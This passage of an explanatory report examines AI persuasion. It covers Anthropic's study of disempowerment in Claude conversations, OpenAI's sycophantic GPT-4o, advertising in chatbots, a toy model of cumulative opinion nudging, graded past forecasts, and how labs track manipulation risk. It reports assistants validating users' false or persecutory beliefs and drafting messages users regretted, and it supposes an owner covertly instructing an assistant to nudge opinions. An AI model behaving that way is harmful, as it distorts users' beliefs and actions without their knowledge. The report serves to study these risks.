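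Preferring the chatbot's advice could weaken a defence against manipulation, because friends often tell people when they are wrong. But the preference appeared early in the trial and then persisted, which suggests a quick adjustment more than a steady build-up. People's mood after each conversation and their certainty in their own views stayed level or declined slightly. Only the feeling of being understood kept growing, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

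### Disempowerment in real conversations

In trials, researchers decide who talks to which chatbot. To study how people use a chatbot without being assigned one, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

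They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might press her to put jobs above nature when she cares more about nature, which would distort her judgement. Or it might write a public comment for her that misstates her position, which would distort her actions.

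A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They rated it as mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a wrong statistic would be mild, for example, while confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them would be severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

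| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at the rate in the first row, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was concentrated in certain subjects, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those about software.

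When Claude distorted people's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them, and seldom by inventing facts. Some users believed that colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Others had Claude write every message they sent to someone they were dating. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in about 1 in 5,600 they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it at once. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice don't always go back and say so.

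Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Their ratings were below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its assistant on these ratings would therefore learn about the messages that embarrassed users, but would not learn about the false beliefs.

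Most of these cases do not fit the usual picture of manipulation, because nobody was steering the users towards a goal. The users asked what to do or whether they were right, and seldom objected to the answer. When an AI agrees with its users, it moves each of them further in the direction they were already going, so it might barely change a country's average opinion even if it seriously harmed some people.

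AI models made nearly all of the judgements behind these figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Moderate distortions of belief were about five times as common as severe ones, so such errors could inflate the number of severe cases.

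Even a very accurate classifier can give a misleading estimate of how often rare events occur. If it wrongly flagged severe distortion of belief in just 1 of every 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors would make up about 0.05 per cent of all conversations, or about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent in which the researchers found such distortion. The researchers don't claim to have measured the rates precisely, and they warn that the model's summaries of groups of conversations were also sometimes inaccurate.

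The researchers also found that, among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. Claude may have changed, and different people may have been using it or rating conversations. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems.

All of this evidence comes from one company's assistant, and the study examined single conversations rather than following people over time. Most outside researchers can't repeat it with other assistants. Anthropic accepts that AI companies often choose the questions for the analyses they publish, and it has let three outside institutions run studies on its data as a pilot.

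### Advertising and steered purchases

A company may have a financial reason to influence its users even if it has no political aims. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for some American users. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT says. Such adverts resemble those beside ordinary search results. Letting companies pay to alter the answer itself, as in Burtell and Woodside's example of the chatbot that recommends a restaurant, would be a much bigger change. Anthropic lists business incentives among the reasons an AI might exploit users' emotions at the expense of their wellbeing.

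The experiments on investments and charity donations suggest that chatbots can steer spending, though participants risked only imaginary money or small bonuses. Akbulut and colleagues also cite research by Sandra Matz and others in which personalised messages from ChatGPT changed how much people were willing to pay. A better test would randomly vary which of two similar products an assistant recommends to real customers and record what they buy and whether they return it.

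Commercial influence could grow faster than political influence, because sales give quicker feedback than elections and the effect only has to last until the customer buys. If an assistant advises on 100 million purchases a month and changes 2 per cent of them, it redirects 2 million.

### How small effects could add up

Opinions are different, because a shift has to last until it matters. In a toy model of repeated contact, with invented numbers, an assistant nudges someone towards a view once a week. Each nudge adds 1 point on a 100-point scale, and 90 per cent of the total shift remains from one week to the next.

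The shift is 1 point after the first week, 1.9 after the second (0.9 + 1) and 2.71 after the third. After *n* weeks it is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which gives 6.5 points after 10 weeks. It levels off at 10 points, where the tenth that fades each week equals the 1 point that new contact adds. In general, the limit is the weekly gain divided by the share that fades each week, so it depends heavily on that share.

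| Share of the total that survives each week | Shift after 10 weeks | Shift after a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 95% | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 40.7 | 100 |

After ten weeks, the last two rows differ by less than 2 points, but after a year they differ by 22. A trial of a few weeks could therefore easily fail to distinguish a modest influence from a much larger one.

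The experiments on single conversations don't show which row is most realistic. In the American voter study, about a third of the effect remained after a month. If it faded at a constant rate, about 77 per cent of it would remain from one week to the next, and the limit would be about 4.5 points. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, 15 per cent of the AI's effect remained after roughly five to ten months. The same assumption gives 92 to 96 per cent remaining each week and a limit of 12 to 23 points. Opinions may change back quickly at first and then more slowly, in which case no single rate would be right.

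The model also assumes that every contact adds the same amount. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute says in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that influence accumulates over time and can increase with repeated exposure. Her institute's trial supports this for attachment and for beliefs about AI, but people also found the warm chatbots less engaging over the weeks. The weekly gain could therefore grow or shrink at first, but it must eventually shrink because nobody can move past the end of the scale. The companion and sycophancy trials measured attachment, advice-seeking and wellbeing, so they don't show what happens when a chatbot argues for the same political position every week. Even the figure of 1 point a week is a guess, and most conversations with an assistant are not about politics.

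Assistants also don't all have to push in the same direction. If 60 per cent of people used an assistant that eventually moved them 10 points one way, and the rest used one that moved them 10 points the other way, the average would shift by only 2 points. Sycophantic assistants might leave the average unchanged while moving people on each side of a question 10 points further towards their own side, which would put the two sides 20 points further apart. A poll that reported only the average would not show this change.

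The model also applies to a neutral assistant whose new owner tells it to start nudging everyone. If 90 per cent of any shift survives each week, users would move half of the eventual 10 points in about seven weeks. That is slower than the two days OpenAI took to release the sycophantic GPT-4o, but fast enough to affect an election if the owner started in September. If the scheme were exposed and the nudging stopped, about half of the shift would remain seven weeks later.

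## Past predictions checked, and what experts and laboratories expect

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, several people predicted how much AI would influence opinion by 2026. Some of their predictions have since proved right and others wrong.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes set out pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios, each describing the world after five years and after ten. A reply, apparently by Kokotajlo, added a fourth scenario for 2026. A few months earlier, in *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) had described the coming years one at a time. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and went on to 2023. He expected events to diverge from his account quickly.

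In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post.

| Forecast | Made, and due | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all teenagers try a romantic chatbot, and 30% of young single people use one regularly (Barnes, pessimistic) | 2021, for 2026 | By one estimate, about 70% of American teenagers had used AI companions. In Britain, 8% of adults used AI weekly for any kind of companionship or support. | Probably too high (moderate) |
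| Marketers pay for companions to promote their products (Barnes, pessimistic) | 2021, for 2026 | OpenAI planned adverts in ChatGPT but said it would keep them out of the answers. | Wrong for ChatGPT (moderate), unknown for smaller products |
| Assistants learn to support what users already think (Barnes, central) | 2021, for 2026 | Training on users' ratings contributed to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. | Largely right (high) |
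| Western governments make assistants pass on official election guidance (Barnes, central) | 2021, for 2026 | The United States had no federal law on AI in elections. | Wrong for the United States (high) |
| Censorship becomes about 100 times cheaper (reply to Barnes) | 2021, for 2026 | No measurement of the cost over time. | Unknown |
| Propaganda becomes twice as effective (reply to Barnes) | 2021, for 2026 | No comparable measurement. AI adverts had no obvious effect on the midterms. | No sign of it (low) |
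| AI boosts much of the political content on American social media (Kokotajlo) | 2021, for 2024 | Researchers found no outsized effect on the 2024 elections, but many AI-run accounts may have escaped notice. | Probably wrong (moderate) |
| The internet splits into ideological territories, each with its own AI propaganda and censorship (Kokotajlo) | 2021, for 2026 | Some partisan networks grew, but left-wing and right-wing users still shared X. | Wrong (high) |
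| Rules on AI propaganda are patchy and often poorly enforced (Kokotajlo) | 2021, for 2026 | About 30 American states had laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, and some required no label. | Right about patchiness (high), less clear on enforcement |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots (Kokotajlo) | 2021, for 2026 | ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025. | Right, if anything too low (high) |
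| Superhuman persuasion comes well before superhuman general intelligence (Altman) | 2023, no date | AI beat expert persuaders in text conversations. | Depends on the meaning of "superhuman" |

The forecasts about ordinary users were more accurate than those about propagandists. People took up chatbots at least as fast as Kokotajlo expected, and companies trained assistants on human approval, much as Barnes expected. Governments and political campaigns either used the technology less than the gloomier scenarios suggested or hid their use of it well.

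### Companions and assistants

Barnes's forecast is hard to prove wrong because she described three scenarios without saying how likely each was, and many possible results would fit one of them. Her pessimistic scenario had 30 per cent of young single people regularly using an AI companion, while her optimistic one had perhaps 5 per cent of the population using romantic chatbots.

Surveys can't settle this either, because they often combine companionship and emotional support in one category. A man who tells ChatGPT about a bad day at work may count the same as a man who has a virtual girlfriend. The British survey found that most people who used AI in these ways used general-purpose assistants, which looks more like the optimistic scenario.

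The AI companions in Barnes's pessimistic scenario were free because marketers paid for the recommendations. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, Altman gave one reason a large company might avoid this. If ChatGPT took money to put a worse hotel above a better one, he said, it would probably be "catastrophic" for its relationship with users. He was more comfortable with charging every hotel the same commission. But fear of losing users' trust restrains a company only if users are likely to find out, and a small companion app has less reputation to lose.

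She correctly predicted in her central scenario that training on customers' reactions would favour agreeing with them. There is less evidence for her claim that assistants would also present weak versions of the other side. She expected assistants to still be useful but obviously limited after five years, whereas by then one had beaten elite debaters.

Kokotajlo imagined a similar mistake in his account of 2024. A company trains a chatbot to keep conversations going, the chatbot stalls so blatantly that everyone notices, and the company corrects the training. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 went much the same way, except that the training rewarded users' approval instead of longer conversations. His story leaves out the harder case, in which the fault is too slight for anyone to notice.

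The reply to Barnes also predicted that even her "moderately competent persuasion" would not arrive within five years. This prediction seems to have been correct, though nobody has run the test her definition requires. In one trial, even after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were on average no keener on its advice than on their friends' advice, and her definition of a persuasive assistant requires more than that.

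### Propaganda and censorship

*What 2026 looks like* predicted that Russia and other governments would use language models to produce propaganda cheaply, and that AI-run accounts would boost much of the political discussion on Twitter and Reddit by 2024. Political campaigns would poll people at random to find out which material changes their opinions, then train models on the results. Recommendation systems would steer users away from writing anything a censor might remove.

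In the story, the internet has four large territories by 2026, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons lead a Christian coalition that builds its own email program, social network and payment system, all of them buggy because the coalition lacks money and engineers. Most people stay in one territory and take on its opinions without noticing.

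For *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo to assess the story. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had increased less than he feared. His usual explanation was that governments, companies and campaigns had been slow to use the technology for bad ends, but he was no longer sure of it.

He also suspected that he had misjudged politics. In 2021 he thought many technology companies leaned left and shaped public discussion by removing content. He assumed they would continue with better tools, and that their opponents would leave and build their own platforms. Instead the practice became unfashionable, and some companies began supporting Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. If this is why the forecast failed, the failure is weak evidence about how persuasive AI can be.

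Collier suggested another reason, that partisan chatbots are hard to build. Musk's company xAI tried with Grok and had limited success. Models from different companies, including Chinese ones, tend to give similar answers to many contested questions, probably because they learn from similar texts. Kokotajlo replied that a competent manipulator would bias a model only very slightly, since obvious bias backfires, and would judge the bias by its effect on users over many conversations. He did not think companies were doing this, because no whistleblower had come forward and a company would first need a way to measure whether its users' opinions had changed.

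Kokotajlo said he had "huge error bars" on the effect of AI-run accounts, which might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising, or negligible. His uncertainty is fair given the evidence, but it also shows how vague the forecast was. If he had predicted that AI would produce a tenth of the political posts on Reddit by 2024, researchers could at least have tried to count them. One reader of the interview argued that he had been right, because flattering assistants, automatic removal of posts and recommendation systems now shape what people think. Almost any influence would count as propaganda under that interpretation, so the forecast could hardly have been wrong.

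The reply to Barnes gave numbers, but checking them would require comparing later measurements with ones from around 2020, which its writer didn't have.

Part of Barnes's pessimistic scenario for state propaganda came true. She expected it to become very hard to tell bots from ordinary internet users, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. She also expected states to find it easy to fake the majority view online. Convincing text would help, but they would also need accounts that other people notice and believe.

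### Who grades the forecasts

Kokotajlo's essay has a good reputation, which could make its claims about persuasion seem more reliable than they were. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) graded 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. He judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong (these are the sums of his yearly figures, but he printed totals of 8 and 6 for the last two). He judged about one in ten claims wrong for 2022 and 2023, but nearly a third for 2024. He also had the impression that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society.

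A forecaster can be right about the cost of training models and wrong about how they affect elections. *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then corrects this and lists propaganda among the exceptions. A reader who remembered only the first statement would trust his views on persuasion more than his record justifies.

Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. He also had a language model without web search grade the claims for the first two years, and its scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

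The model found a claim about persuasion that Spicer had missed while carefully reading the essay for predictions. Kokotajlo had written in passing that the first major use of AI trained to change opinions would be to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022. Few of the essay's other claims about persuasion include both a date and a purpose.

People remember forecasts selectively in other ways too. Few would look up an obscure essay from 2021 that got everything wrong, so famous forecasts are probably more accurate than most. Sceptics can point to the deepfake panic of 2024 and forget that hardly anyone expected so many people to ask a chatbot about their marriage.

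There are also far fewer independent forecasts than claims. Barnes based her report heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, and Kokotajlo wrote about the same questions in the same small community. If they shared a mistaken assumption, such as that propagandists would adopt new tools quickly, several of their forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

Some time after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo added a note to *What 2026 looks like* saying he had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda. He wasn't sure why, and thought he might just be in a more optimistic mood, so his change of mind may not reflect new evidence.

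### What counts as superhuman

The Decoder (2025), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023*, concluded that 2025 had proved Altman right. Whether that is correct depends on which people the AI has to outperform, and at which tasks.

| Meaning of "superhuman persuasion" | Had AI achieved it by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| More persuasive than most people in a short text conversation | Yes |
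| More persuasive than experts in the same conversation | Yes at its normal speed and length. When researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies, it drew level with trained debaters. |
| More persuasive than the most charismatic people, given months and any means of communication | Nobody has tested this. |
| Able to convince most people of almost anything | No evidence. The average shift in the experiments with experts was about 13 points. |

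Altman's forecast counts as a success so far under the first two meanings, which are a natural reading of his words. The forecast is frightening because of the fourth meaning, superpersuasion.

Altman also predicted that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence, which has no agreed test either. No one can check that order until superhuman general intelligence arrives. He gave no date for either, so he could not be wrong about how soon they would arrive.

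By October 2025, Altman's worry had shifted from an exceptionally persuasive AI to an ordinarily persuasive one with an enormous audience. He told Cowen that most people who think about AI safety fear either criminals using AI or an AI that deliberately takes over. He was more scared that the whole world would talk to one model and that it "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Neither gave a numerical estimate.

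### Concern is not a forecast of speed

Surveys of experts mostly measure worry. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 how much concern various scenarios deserved, from none to extreme. All the researchers had published at leading AI conferences. For AI manipulating large-scale trends in public opinion, 79 per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme", the figure Simon and Altay cite. Only the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, drew those answers from more respondents, at 86 per cent.

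The 79 per cent figure shows that most respondents took the harm seriously, but not how soon they expected it or how persuasive they thought AI would become. Two researchers could both answer "extreme" while one expects a takeover within three years and the other expects democracy to decay over thirty years. A third might expect very rapid change but answer "a little" because she trusts people to adapt.

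The respondents were also experts on AI, not on voters. About 15 per cent of those invited took part, and they answered before the 2024 elections and the large experiments on conversations. People who study or run campaigns might have been better judges of persuasion, but the dozen Chen and colleagues consulted about adverts disagreed widely.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI included persuasion among the dangers to test for before releasing a model, alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It reserved the highest level of persuasion risk for a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

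In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. It also lists five further dangers for research, which don't include persuasion either. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of use and by watching for violations after release.

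OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be one that people could not have caused in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

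Mass persuasion fits these criteria badly. A chatbot that swung an election might kill nobody, and a test of how far it moves opinions in ten minutes would poorly predict the damage it could do. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found only the last criterion as a technical ground for leaving persuasion out. He accepted that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people could deal with after they begin. But he argued that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it began, which is close to Barnes's point of no return. If he is right, persuasion could meet the last criterion even if it worked slowly.

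One of OpenAI's research categories, long-range autonomy, still covers some manipulation. It includes a model that carries out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, tricking people where necessary. An AI that deceives a few people to get into a computer system would therefore still fall under OpenAI's categories, but one that shifts the opinions of millions no longer would.

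OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o nine days after the date on the new framework. The old persuasion tests might not have caught the problem, since they did not measure flattery. OpenAI later said it would treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The company was therefore again addressing some concerns about influence on users, though outside its framework for severe risks.

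### Google DeepMind and the international report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, probably causing severe harm. The company said the addition put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. In 2026 its researchers published the experiments on policy, finance and health, which offer one way to test for this danger.

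The two companies could agree about the evidence and still reach these decisions. Google DeepMind's definition does not require immediate harm and allows for influence that builds up over many exchanges. OpenAI's criteria favour dangers that happen quickly or cannot be remedied. Neither decision is a prediction about whether manipulation will be sudden or gradual.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts with the backing of some 30 countries, comes closer to addressing the question. It reports that AI can change beliefs in experiments but finds much less evidence from ordinary life, so it leaves open whether the risk will rise sharply or level off. It came out in February, before the experiments with elite debaters and before the midterms. The experiments strengthened the evidence about what AI can do in a conversation, and the midterms gave little sign of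 a large effect on votes.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were judging their own products, whereas the report's writers do not sell chatbots. OpenAI would have had to delay or restrict a model that reached a high level of persuasion risk, so dropping the category removed a possible obstacle to its business. Google DeepMind's researchers chose the tests for Google's model. A company can also gain from sounding worried, because advertisers and investors can take a warning that its product might be dangerously persuasive as a sign that it works. Outsiders can repeat some of the experiments, as academics and the UK AI Security Institute have done with several companies' models, but only the companies can see how their assistants affect people who use them every day.
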